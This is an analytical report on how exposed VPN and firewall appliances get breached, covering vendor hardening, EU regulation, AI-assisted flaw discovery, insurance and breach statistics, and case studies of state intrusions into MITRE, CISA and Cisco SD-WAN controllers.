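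Better evidence would come from comparing versions of the same product. If a maker published how many appliances ran each version, and investigators recorded the version in every break-in, outsiders could see whether the rebuilt software was compromised less often. The pledge already suggests publishing the number of appliances on each version, as a measure of patching.

### Changes inside the appliance

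Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go prevent a program from writing outside the space set aside for its data. In such a language, WatchGuard's login program would normally have rejected the overlong identity or stopped, instead of overwriting memory. A hacker known as Aleph One explained how to exploit such errors as early as November 1996, in the magazine *Phrack*. Rewriting a whole firewall would take years, so it makes sense to begin with the programs that read data from strangers before login.

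These languages do little to prevent logic errors. They would not have stopped Palo Alto Networks from shipping a management page that failed to require a password, or Zscaler from shipping a broker that failed to verify a signature. A program in any language can also pass untrusted input to the system as a command.

Removing old web components can help against both kinds of error. Replacing them is less certain to help, since the new web server still has to process requests from strangers. Ivanti also added a web application firewall, which blocks incoming requests that resemble known attacks. The firewall may stop some exploits, but it is another program that processes input from the internet.

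Secure boot, or verified start-up, is meant to stop intruders from keeping their access by tampering with the software that starts a device. A protected component checks the maker's signature on the first program the device runs, that program checks the next, and so on until the operating system is running. If someone has altered one of these programs, the check fails. Cisco said in September 2025 that it had seen altered read-only memory only on ASA models without secure boot, which is good evidence that secure boot makes lasting tampering harder. But FIRESTARTER later survived patches on a Firepower device whose start-up checks CISA had expected to catch the earlier tampering. Secure boot also cannot stop attackers from exploiting a correctly signed program while it is running. The group that attacked Ivanti's VPN left no backdoor and used the exploit again whenever it wanted to run a command.

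Ivanti also gives each appliance its own random key for encrypting stored passwords, so a key stolen from one customer's device can't decrypt the passwords on another's (Ivanti, 2026). Separate keys offer less protection on a device the intruder controls, because the appliance has to decrypt its passwords to use them.

Ivanti's chief executive said the company was introducing automatic patching for appliances connected to its cloud service. This would help owners who need to patch twice in three weeks, as in October 2026. But it also lets Ivanti's cloud change the software on many customers' appliances, which makes the cloud a more valuable target. A faulty update could also cut off many organisations at once, so some owners will want to test updates before installing them.

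### Logs and memory an owner can examine

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre led the part of the February 2025 allied package written for device makers, *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications for producers of network devices and appliances*. The guidance sets a minimum for forensic visibility, meaning how much an owner or investigator can learn about what happened on a device. It covers logs and copies of the device's memory and storage.

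A device should record security-relevant events by default, including logins and configuration changes, and send the records to another system almost immediately. The group in the Ivanti attack removed evidence from two sets of logs. If those logs had been promptly copied to another system, an owner would probably still have had the records of the first requests.

Logs also contain only what the makers' software was written to record. The other part of the specification therefore covers data that investigators collect themselves. Memory holds the running programs, open connections and often the remains of an exploit, but its contents are lost when the device loses power. Storage holds files, settings and saved logs. In the Ivanti case, Volexity reconstructed the attack from images of memory and storage, and from core dumps that the exploit had caused.

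Volexity needed Ivanti's cooperation to collect those images. Few owners could expect a maker's engineers to join an investigation within days, and during a large campaign the makers would have to choose whom to help first. Under the allied specification, owners could collect the evidence without waiting for the maker.

Ivanti's integrity checker, the file-checking tool that some intruders evaded in 2024, is narrower. Ivanti reports that the tool alerted a customer on the day of an attack that the company disclosed in January 2025. Such a tool has much less to find when an attack leaves no backdoor, as in October 2026.

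Better visibility has drawbacks. A copy of memory may contain passwords and private keys, so the collection feature must be hard to misuse. Disk encryption and locked start-up, which protect the device from intruders, can also keep its owner's investigators out unless the maker builds a controlled way in. Smaller organisations may have no one who can interpret the results. The specification's main benefit is to shorten the months that state groups now spend unnoticed on appliances, and to give makers the evidence they need to fix the flaw for everyone else. It does not prevent the first break-in and, like the pledge, it is voluntary.

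### Duties in law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes several of these practices compulsory for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the text adopted in October 2024, makers must, from 11 September 2026, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Ivanti's zero-days of October 2026 came less than a month after the reporting duty began.

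Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products will then have to ship without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, limit the interfaces open to attack, and record relevant security events. Makers will have to supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Firewalls generally need assessment by an outside body. Makers of VPN products and routers can assess their own products if they follow recognised standards.

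The duty to limit open interfaces fills the pledge's most important gap for edge devices. Its effect will depend on the standards and on how strictly assessors read them. A maker can plausibly argue that a VPN needs a login page on the internet, and a ban on known flaws does not cover zero-days. The main duties also do not apply to products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially modifies them, though the reporting duty does. Owners will therefore still be using appliances built under the old rules for years.

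Security experts objected to the reporting duty while the law was being drafted, because it gives government bodies early knowledge of flaws that may not have a patch, and state hackers would want that information. The danger is real but limited, since the duty applies only to flaws that someone is already exploiting. Having to report within a day also makes it harder for a maker to fix a flaw silently.

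On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew its requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development practices before agencies could use their products. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the office's complaint that the old rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may now set their own requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). A large agency could demand more from firewall makers than a signed form, but makers no longer face a common minimum across the government, and the pledge does not set one. Britain's product-security law bans default passwords, as ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* notes, but it applies to consumer smart devices rather than business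 software.

### Flaw finding with AI

AI has sharply increased the number of flaws that makers and researchers find. According to Greig, Microsoft fixed 1,407 in October 2026, up from a record 973 the month before and more than in all of 2020. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* that CISA was ending its weekly summaries to help companies sort through the large number of AI-generated reports. These figures cover software in general, and there is no comparable count for appliances.

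Vendors have the source code of their products, while outsiders usually have to work from the finished program. Some vendors also work directly with AI developers. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to defend widely used open-source software, much of which is found in appliances. Cisco takes part alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In July, the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

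Whether early access to a strong model is enough depends on how much the flaws that makers and attackers find overlap. Consider­ing a hypothetical gateway with 20 exploitable flaws, the maker has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, and a state group would have a 50% chance of finding each. If the two searches are independent, there is a 5% chance that the maker leaves a given flaw unfixed and the group finds it. The group then has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one unfixed flaw. If the maker finds and fixes 99%, that chance falls to about 10%.

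The searches may not be independent, however. If both sides use similar models in similar ways, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a maker who searches first will remove most of what the group would have found. But the group could still find flaws the maker missed if it has better tools or stolen source code, or spends longer on one product than the maker's team can. Searching first therefore helps most when the maker starts early and searches thoroughly, and when patches reach owners before attackers find the same flaws.

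The last step, fixing the flaws, is the slowest. A maker has to confirm each report, write a fix and test it on many models, and the owner then has to install it. In October 2026 Ivanti released patches for two flaws while it was still working on a fix for a third, although attackers were already using all three. If a maker receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 60, it has 480 known but unfixed flaws after a year. It can fix the most dangerous first, but attackers may be able to combine flaws that look minor with others.

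Each patch can also help attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maker changed, then build an exploit to use against owners who have not updated. AI makes that comparison faster too.

Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, argue that the flaws AI is finding belong to classes that programmers have known for 20 years, and that owners cannot keep up by patching faster. Their organisation exists to promote this view and is asking for donations, but WatchGuard's memory errors and the command injection common in appliances are good examples of these long-known flaws. They propose removing whole classes of flaw at the source, which would also cut the backlog because a maker would not need to find and fix each instance. Owners will have to wait, because a product line takes years to rewrite, and until then a state group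 with similar tools can search the same old code.

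## What breach statistics and insurance claims show

Insurers and incident investigators can count how often attackers got into organisations with different kinds of remote access. Their figures are the nearest thing to outcome data on VPNs and firewalls, but they mostly cover attacks by criminals rather than states, and the organisations being compared differ in much more than their VPNs.

### Ransomware claims at one insurer

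At-Bay sells cyber insurance and security services to nearly 40,000 American businesses, most of them small or medium-sized. Its *InsurSec Report 2026* draws on claims under its policies from 2021 to the first quarter of 2026, and on more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one business insured for one year). The company collects data on each customer's technology when it writes the policy and during the year, and adds the investigation's findings after a claim.

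Among ransomware cases with a known entry route, the share in which attackers entered through a VPN rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. Adding remote desktop software brings the 2025 total for remote access to 87%. Email led to no ransomware claims that year.

The VPN share of attacks can rise because attacks through VPNs increase or because other attacks fall. At-Bay publishes an index of how often its customers claim for ransomware, set at 100 for 2021. The index was 83 in 2023, 97 in 2024 and 99 in 2025. If cases with no known route split the same way as the rest, multiplying the index by each year's shares gives about 32, 64 and 72 for attacks through VPNs, and 51, 33 and 27 for all other attacks. By this estimate, VPN attacks doubled in 2024 and rose by about an eighth in 2025, while attacks through other routes fell in both years.

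The criminal group Akira was behind more than 40% of the ransomware claims in 2025, and 86% of its victims had a SonicWall device. SonicWall products featured in 55% of the ransomware cases that began with remote access, and Fortinet's in 17%. These shares depend partly on how many customers own each brand. At-Bay had named Cisco's and Citrix's VPNs as the riskiest for 2024, so the data are a poor guide to which brand to buy. At-Bay also doubts that the underlying weaknesses are unique to SonicWall.

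### Firms with and without a VPN

At-Bay estimated the risk of owning a VPN by comparing owners with other firms in a ranking of security products published in October 2025. The ranking was based on more than 100,000 policy years from 2021 to the first quarter of 2025. At-Bay's press release, *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025), states that businesses running their own VPN were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. At-Bay's *6 key findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* compares VPN users with businesses that had no detectable VPN, and gives a ratio of 6.8 for Cisco and Citrix users and 3.7 for users of other self-managed VPNs. The press release gives neither a margin of error nor the number of attacks behind the ratios.

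At-Bay scans its customers' systems, presumably from outside, so a firm may count as having no "detectable" VPN if it uses one that doesn't reply to unauthenticated packets, such as WireGuard. The ratio would then partly compare firms with visible VPNs to firms with hidden ones, which is closer to a measure of exposure than At-Bay's wording suggests.

But firms with no detectable VPN probably include many that keep all their work in cloud services and have no internal network for criminals to encrypt. A manufacturer that replaced its VPN with an access broker would still have file servers and production machinery. Its risk might fall, but there is no reason to expect it to fall as low as that of a consultancy that owns only laptops.

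### Verizon's breaches

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, has published a yearly study of breaches for almost two decades. Nearly a hundred organisations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, contribute cases, which Verizon converts to a common format. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. A case counts as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data.

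Verizon counted about 20,000 breaches, excluding those that resulted from employees' mistakes or misuse. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of them, up from 20% in the previous edition, making this the most common way in for the first time. Credential abuse, in which an attacker logs in with a stolen or guessed password, fell from 22% to 13%. Part of that fall occurred because Verizon began to count separately the cases in which an attacker talks somebody into granting access. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been 16%. It also remains common later in an attack, and appeared at some stage in 39% of breaches.

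The rise in exploits may also be partly an artefact of how Verizon collects its data. For this edition, Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware groups and on large extortion and espionage campaigns. In such a campaign, one flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of victims, and each counts as a separate breach. Verizon's margin of error, at most 0.9 percentage points for the full set of breaches, covers sampling error but not changes in where the cases come from.

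### The 22% and the 5%

The 31% covers exploits against every kind of software. Many summaries give 22% for edge devices, a figure from Verizon's 2025 edition. Edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of the exploitation Verizon recorded in that edition, up from 3% a year earlier, according to the original sentence quoted by SecurityWeek. Web applications accounted for 42%, according to DomainTools. Exploits began only 20% of breaches in that edition, so the 22% would amount to roughly 4% of all breaches. Cybele Software's *DBIR 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, assigns the 22% to the wrong year and misstates it in the headline as a share of all breaches.

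The nearest figure in the 2026 edition is the 5% of breaches that involved a network device, such as a router, firewall or VPN gateway. The percentage covers only breaches where Verizon knew which kind of asset the attackers had compromised. Verizon gives 1.5% for the year before. That earlier figure was 0.3% in the 2025 edition, but Verizon has since moved remote-access cases from its server category to its network-device category.

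Eclypsium (2026), which sells security products for such equipment, attributes part of the rise from 1.5% to 5% to the reclassification. But Verizon's wording suggests that the 1.5% already follows the new rules, in which case attacks on network devices more than tripled as a share of its cases. Either way, the 5% is not comparable with the 22%. The older series implies that edge devices figured in about 4% of breaches in a year for which the newer series gives 1.5%, so the two series must count different things.

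The 5% figure is also hard to reconcile with At-Bay's 73%. At-Bay counts the routes attackers took in ransomware attacks on American businesses only, while Verizon counts what attackers compromised in breaches of every kind. Verizon's group of complex attacks, which it calls system intrusions, is a fairer comparison because 77% of them involved ransomware. VPNs were a route in about 16% of system intrusions, still far below At-Bay's share. Contributors probably differ in which step of an attack they record, and neither percentage represents organisations in general.

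### How quickly owners fix exploited flaws

Verizon also obtained scan data from more than 13,000 organisations, covering flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed 26% of the catalogued flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They fixed another 58% on only some machines and left 16% untouched. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32. Organisations also had more catalogued flaws to fix, with the median rising from 11 to 16.

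In a separate set of scan records, between 60% and 70% of the vulnerable installations were still open seven days after detection in every year from 2022 to 2025. After four weeks, 35% were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024.

Owners appear to treat edge devices as more urgent than other equipment. SecurityWeek's account of the 2025 edition gives a full repair rate of about 54% for flaws in these devices, against 38% for all catalogued flaws in the same period. The 54% figure covers only 17 flaws, according to Tenable, which analysed the repair data with Verizon.

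Slow patching strengthens the case for taking devices off the internet. An exposed flaw often stays open for weeks after a scanner finds it, on top of any time before the patch existed, which Mandiant tries to measure with its estimate of minus seven days. But these patching figures do not show how many of the unpatched organisations were breached, and they have little relevance to an organisation that patches its firewalls overnight.

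### Exploits or passwords

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) summarises the company's investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32%. Voice phishing, in which an attacker phones an employee or help desk and talks them into giving access, came second at 11%. Neither Mandiant nor its parent Google is on Verizon's list of contributors, so it is mildly reassuring that Mandiant's 32% is close to Verizon's 31%. Both figures include exploits of web servers and business applications as well as edge devices.

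In Rapid7's investigations, by contrast, attackers most often got in through a valid account with no second login factor. The findings can all be right, because an organisation that requires a second factor everywhere has closed that route, and exploits will then make up a larger share of the attacks that still succeed against it. For a well-run organisation, the overall averages probably understate the importance of exploits.

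Investigators also have to decide where an attack began. The most common starting point in Mandiant's ransomware cases, at 30%, was "prior compromise", meaning that one group had broken in and handed its access to another. The median handover took 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. If the first group had come in through a VPN, an insurer might well record the same case as a VPN intrusion.

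### How a fourfold ratio can shrink

The nearly fourfold ratio in At-Bay's data is easy to misuse, because firms that own VPNs may be at greater risk for other reasons. A third factor, such as size, could make a firm more likely both to own a VPN and to suffer an attack, which statisticians call confounding.

Firm size is a strong candidate for explaining any link between running a VPN and claiming for ransomware. In At-Bay's data for 2025, the largest firms claimed for ransomware about 4.5 times as often as the smallest. They have more employees, suppliers and systems to attack, and criminals can demand more from them. Larger firms are presumably also more likely to run their own VPN. The following invented figures show how much size could matter.

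| Group | Firms | Ransomware attacks in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no VPN | 7,000 | 28 | 0.4% |
| Large, no VPN | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Small, own VPN | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% |
| Large, own VPN | 4,000 | 120 | 3.0% |

The 8,000 firms with a VPN suffer 160 attacks (2%) and the 8,000 without one suffer 40 (0.5%), so VPN owners appear to face four times the risk. But the ratio is 2.5 among small firms (1.0% against 0.4%) and the same among large firms. The rest of the fourfold difference arises because half of the VPN owners are large, compared with one in eight of the other firms. Large firms overall suffer attacks 4.3 times as often as small ones in this example, close to the difference At-Bay found.

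Accounting for neglected maintenance could shrink the ratio further. A firm that still runs an old VPN appliance may also have unpatched servers, weak passwords and no working backups. Suppose that neglectful firms suffer four times as many attacks as careful firms of the same size, and that half of VPN owners are neglectful, compared with a fifth of other firms. If a careful firm's risk is 1, neglect alone raises the average to 2.5 among VPN owners and 1.6 among the rest, a ratio of about 1.56. Adjusting for this would reduce the earlier ratio from 2.5 to 1.6.

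An analyst can also adjust too much by correcting for neglect of the VPN itself. Attacks that result from that neglect are part of the harm of owning a VPN, and a cloud provider that installs its own patches would prevent some of them. The analyst should still adjust for neglect elsewhere in the network. At-Bay's press release does not mention an adjustment for size, industry or maintenance.

Some errors could have made the ratio too small. If At-Bay's scans missed vulnerable VPNs, attacks through them would have raised the apparent risk of firms recorded as having none. The insurer also warns customers about dangerous equipment and can decline to cover the worst cases, so its customers with VPNs may be safer than VPN owners elsewhere.

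Confounding is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the investigators also recorded how the attackers got in. In 2024, according to At-Bay, attackers used a remote access tool in 80% of ransomware cases, and 83% of those cases involved a VPN device, so about two-thirds of all the ransomware attacks came through a VPN. If firms with VPNs were attacked more only because they were large or careless, they should suffer more attacks by every route.

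The entry records cannot show how many of those attackers would have got in some other way if there had been no VPN. In Akira's campaign, few may have done so. At-Bay infers from the speed of the attacks and the victims' equipment that the group picked targets because they had SonicWall devices, so a firm without one might not have been targeted at all.

### Stolen VPN passwords

In claims data, a "VPN intrusion" can mean either that an attacker exploited a flaw in the VPN or that one logged in with an employee's password. In one attack At-Bay describes, the Akira group used stolen VPN credentials at 2:10 a.m. to probe 126 machines inside a customer's network. At-Bay's monitoring staff noticed within ten minutes and cut off the access within fifteen.

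Criminals readily buy and sell such logins. Verizon examined four years of criminals' offers to sell access to organisations. Of the 876 offers with a known type of connection, 44% were for VPNs. An ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300, so a criminal has little reason to look for a zero-day.

Stolen passwords and pre-authentication flaws need different remedies. A second login factor stops most uses of a stolen password and lets the owner keep the VPN, but it does nothing against a pre-authentication flaw. Moving to a cloud service removes the exposed appliance, but an attacker with a stolen password can still get in if the new service accepts a password alone. At-Bay's ratio combines both kinds of attack, so an organisation that already has strong logins should expect removing its VPN to protect it from criminals less than the ratio implies.

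### An insurer with services to sell

At-Bay sells managed detection and response, a service in which analysts monitor customers' computers around the clock and shut out intruders, and its 2026 report repeatedly recommends such services. At-Bay reports that 60% of Akira's victims had leading endpoint detection software, and that the only victims to avoid full encryption also had round-the-clock monitoring. It also reports that no customer of its own service filed an Akira claim in 2025.

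The last claim is hard to judge without knowing how many customers it covers. If the service were useless and each customer had a 1% chance of an Akira attack in a year, a group of 100 would have had a 37% chance of a year without one. For 1,000 customers, the chance would have been less than one in 20,000. Confounding is a problem here too, because firms that pay for monitoring are probably also more careful in other ways, which would make the product look more effective than it is.

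At-Bay's security chief for customers, Adam Tyra, advises firms to replace vulnerable VPN appliances with cloud-based access, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026). The company has a commercial reason to make remote access look dangerous, since fear of it helps to sell monitoring. But it also insures its customers, so it loses money if it misjudges which of them are at risk. Its basic finding about self-managed VPNs is therefore more credible than a similar claim from a company that only sells replacements, though At-Bay does not adjust it for firm size.

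### Criminals as a stand-in for spies

Espionage accounts for a small part of these datasets. State-affiliated groups were behind close to 15% of the breaches in which Verizon could classify the outside attacker. Mandiant classed 16% of the attacker groups it observed in 2025 as espionage groups and 41% as financially motivated. The ransomware claims presumably involve hardly any espionage.

A criminal who only wants money can attack another firm if the first has no VPN. A state group that wants a particular company's designs will look for another way into that company, perhaps through a supplier, an employee's laptop or a phone call to the help desk. Removing the VPN could therefore prevent most ransomware attacks on a firm but do much less to stop a determined state group.

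The benefit may also be greater against states than against criminals, because state groups more often have zero-days, and hiding or removing the device matters more against those. Criminals can often buy a password, and a second login factor stops many of them. The insurance data cannot show which effect is larger.

Spies are also less likely to appear in the statistics. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue points out that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and a contributor learned of it. Victims of ransomware find out when the gang demands payment, but an intruder who copies files from behind a firewall may stay unnoticed long after the policy year has ended.

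In 2025 Verizon found between 45,000 and 50,000 unsupported wireless modems with a management page open to the internet. Attackers sometimes use such devices as relays to hide the origin of attacks on other organisations. Taking the page off the internet helps prevent this, but claim counts don't reflect that benefit because the modem's owner may lose nothing and never file a claim.

### A study that could isolate the effect

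Verizon describes its work as exploratory and says that proving causes is best left to randomised trials. An insurer could run such a trial by recruiting customers that run their own VPN, grouping them by size and industry, and choosing at random which firms in each group get a free replacement this year and which wait until next year. Random assignment would spread careful and careless firms about evenly between the two sides, and would also tend to balance differences that nobody had thought to measure.

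More groups would help separate the effects of the remedies. One group could keep its VPN and add a second login factor, another could hide the VPN from strangers, and a third could move to an access broker. The insurer should compare firms by the group it assigned them to, even if some never finished the change, because firms that finish are likely to be better run. It should count intrusions by every route, including those by attackers who give up on the VPN and telephone the help desk instead. It would also have to monitor all the groups equally well, because a broker with good logs could otherwise appear to cause more intrusions by detecting more of them.

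Such a trial is feasible for ransomware if the effect is large. If 2% of VPN owners suffer an attack each year and replacement halves that rate, a one-year trial with about 2,300 firms in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If replacement cut the rate by only a fifth, each group would need about 17,000 firms, so a simple two-group comparison would require nearly all of At-Bay's customers.

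A cheaper study could use changes that vendors have already imposed, such as Fortinet's staged removal of its SSL VPN. An insurer that knows its customers' device models and software versions could compare the change in claims after each removal with the change among customers whose devices still had the feature. This would largely control for lasting differences between firms, such as size. But a firm that installs a new version promptly may be improving its security in other ways at the same time, which could also reduce its claims.

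Neither design would work well for espionage. If investigators discovered a state intrusion at one firm in 1,000 each year, and removing the VPN halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 firms in each group. It would also have to run for years, because investigators would discover many of the intrusions only long after they began.

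## What actual intrusions show

Insurance claims record very little espionage, so the best evidence about state groups comes from reports on individual intrusions. A good report identifies the first device the intruders controlled, gives dates, and traces where they went next. Readers can then judge whether keeping that device off the internet would have stopped the intrusion, slowed it or made no difference.

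Whether taking a device off the internet would have stopped an intrusion depends mainly on whether the intruders reached the device from the internet or from a machine they already controlled inside the network. If they came from the internet, it also depends on who else had to connect from outside, because that determines whether the owner could have hidden the device. An intrusion counts here as "stopped" if the exploit could not have reached the device, even though the same group might still have got in another way.

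### MITRE and CISA

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs research centres for the US government and maintains the public list of software flaws. In April 2024 it disclosed that a foreign state's hackers had broken into NERVE, its unclassified network for research and prototyping. MITRE says the intruders controlled one of its Ivanti VPN appliances by 31 December 2023, ten days before Ivanti disclosed the two flaws they had used. They got past the second login factor by taking over the sessions of users who had already logged in.

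Within about a week, the intruders had used a stolen administrator account to reach NERVE's VMware servers. These servers run virtual machines, simulated computers that share the same hardware, and anyone who administers the servers controls every virtual machine on them. The intruders left backdoors there and later copied data out of the network.

MITRE followed advice from Ivanti and the government to upgrade, replace and harden its VPN, but it did not notice that the intruders had moved on to the VMware servers. It discovered the intruders only in April. CISA's order to disconnect Ivanti devices by 2 February did not bind MITRE, and disconnecting by then would have been about a month too late anyway.

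Hiding the VPN in advance would have blocked this route into NERVE, because the flaws were in a service that anyone on the internet could reach. MITRE could have given its researchers WireGuard or an access broker's client software to connect with. NERVE is a collaborative network, so some outside partners might have needed the software too, which would have been inconvenient but feasible.

MITRE had kept NERVE separate from its main corporate network. The intruders tried to move to other MITRE systems and failed, and MITRE found no sign that they had reached its corporate network or its partners. But inside NERVE, they could get from the VPN appliance to the controls of the VMware servers. A separate management network with its own logins would at least have slowed them.

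Intruders used the Ivanti flaws to break into CISA itself. In March 2024 the agency confirmed that it had taken two systems offline after the break-in. One was the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held chemical plants' security plans and details of people vetted to work there. CISA later told those affected that, between 23 and 26 January, intruders had installed a backdoor on the tool's Ivanti appliance and used it several times over two days.

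Four days before that intrusion began, CISA had ordered civilian agencies to apply Ivanti's temporary mitigations. Either this appliance lacked them or the intruders bypassed them, as other attackers did that month.

CISA would have had more difficulty than MITRE taking its appliance off the public internet if chemical companies connected through it, because CISA does not manage their computers. But the law behind the chemical security programme had lapsed in July 2023, so companies no longer had to submit plans, and CISA could probably have closed outside access to the tool with less disruption than usual.

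CISA found no evidence that the intruders had gone beyond the appliance or taken data. It had encrypted the tool's data, and someone who controlled only the appliance could not reach the keys. It also noticed the intrusion within days, while MITRE took more than three months. Taking the appliances off the internet would probably have stopped both break-ins, but once the intruders were in, the damage depended on what they could reach from the VPN appliance and how soon somebody noticed.

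### Firewalls taken over in October 2026

The case for restricting management interfaces is even stronger, because remote staff do not need them. In October 2026 researchers disclosed PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used in many web applications and in the management pages of some firewalls. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes how attackers used these flaws to run commands on firewalls without a password, through exposed management interfaces. The attackers then used Fragnesia, a flaw in the Linux operating system, to go from a limited account to full control.

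The attackers chose their targets from a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices, as Greig (2026) explains in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. They found about 19,000 internet-facing firewalls and cut the list to about 5,000. They then kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a version their exploit could handle, which left 240. They compromised 24 of these, or one in ten. (Dream's own headline figure is 25 servers.)

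On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers only installed a backdoor for later use. They used the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, to continue into the internal network. Dream found evidence that they had extracted credentials and listed the users and groups in the organisation's directory, but it could not determine how far they got.

Dream did not name the firewall's maker, but the targets seem to have been Palo Alto Networks firewalls running outdated software (Fadilpašić, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, 2026). Palo Alto Networks has itself reported such attacks (The Hacker News, *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces*, 2026).

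If the firewalls were Palo Alto's, their owners could not have patched in time. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. Zorz (2026) reported in *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* that no version of the company's firewall software had a fix on 22 October. Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026) adds that by 26 October the company had released fixes for only some versions and planned to finish by the 30th. The PHP project had already published a patch that owners of ordinary web servers could install at once, but firewall owners had to wait for the maker to build it into its closed product. Newer firewall software might still have helped, because the attackers had tailored their exploit to particular versions.

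The maker's severity score was also a poor guide. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-109618 Impact of Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) rates the urgency as moderate, and its score is based on an attacker being able to disable a firewall but not read or change anything on it. Owners who relied on that score would have had little reason to act the same day, though those who had already restricted the management interface would not have needed to.

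Restricting the interface would therefore have stopped these attacks. It would also have kept the management page out of the search results the attackers used to compile their list. Since 2023, BOD 23-02 has required federal civilian agencies to restrict such interfaces, but Dream did not say what kind of government affiliation the victim had, so the directive may not have applied.

Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese group because of the language in the recovered files, the hacking tools, and the use of the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. The use of these models is weak evidence, since they are available to anyone and the attackers had also installed Claude Code, an American product. The choice of countries and interest in government targets point more clearly to espionage, but they do not identify a group.

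### Cisco's branch-office controllers

Some exposed devices serve other machines rather than people. A software-defined wide area network (SD-WAN) links a company's offices over ordinary internet connections. A central controller sets where each office's router sends traffic and distributes the information needed to encrypt it. *Inside KeyDrift* (2026), a report by Cisco's threat researchers at Talos, describes a group that bypassed the login on these controllers and installed software to collect encryption keys for a chosen list of routers. The group's targets included satellite services, defence and aerospace technology, and policy research.

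Talos is highly confident that the group's infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train, a relay network used by the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon. It does not say the two groups are the same. *Silent Train* (2026), by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, describes the network as short-lived chains of hacked home-office routers, smart devices and business equipment. The operators break into relays when they need them, use them against selected targets, and clean up afterwards.

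Black Lotus Labs followed Silent Train for three years and notified hundreds of victims. The resulting investigations uncovered at least four zero-days, and probably a fifth, that Volt Typhoon had used to get in. All were in systems for managing networks or large numbers of computers, including SD-WAN controllers. Such a system is particularly valuable to an attacker because it is designed to control the other machines on the network.

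The controller has to accept connections from branch offices, but offices rarely move, so an owner can usually list their addresses and block all others, or carry the connections over a private line. This is much easier than restricting a VPN for travelling staff, although offices on consumer or mobile connections may have changing addresses. Most owners could therefore have greatly reduced the controller's exposure and kept strangers' requests from reaching the faulty login.

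A list of permitted addresses also works better against a relay network than a list of blocked ones. Blocking Chinese addresses doesn't stop an attack from a hacked router in Texas, and the operators soon abandon any address that defenders identify. A permitted list excludes every relay outside the permitted offices. A group that can break into business equipment on demand could try to create a relay inside one, but it would first have to find out which offices are on the list and break in. Removing exposure would have stopped the direct attack and slowed a group prepared to go through a permitted office.

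### A flaw that attackers reached from inside

Attackers can also use a zero-day to break into a system that is off the internet. Administrators use VMware's vCenter to manage VMware servers and the virtual machines on them. On 19 November 2026 its maker, Broadcom, fixed a flaw that let anyone who could connect to vCenter become an administrator without a password. *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been using the flaw since at least early September.

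Google calls this group, formerly known as UNC5221, Armory Castle. It broke into Ivanti VPNs in 2023 and 2024, and the traces found at MITRE overlapped with Mandiant's description of it. In the vCenter case, the group entered through BeyondTrust Remote Support, an appliance that IT staff use to repair employees' computers remotely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026) dates the use of a zero-day in that product to late August, about seven weeks before BeyondTrust disclosed the flaw.

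Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026) shows that the intruders exploited vCenter after that first compromise. They moved from the support appliance to internal Linux appliances without endpoint detection, and attacked vCenter from there. They took the key that signs vCenter's login tokens and could use it to impersonate users without a second login factor. They also copied the company's directory database from the disk of a virtual machine. They moved the stolen files to the support appliance and probably sent them out from there.

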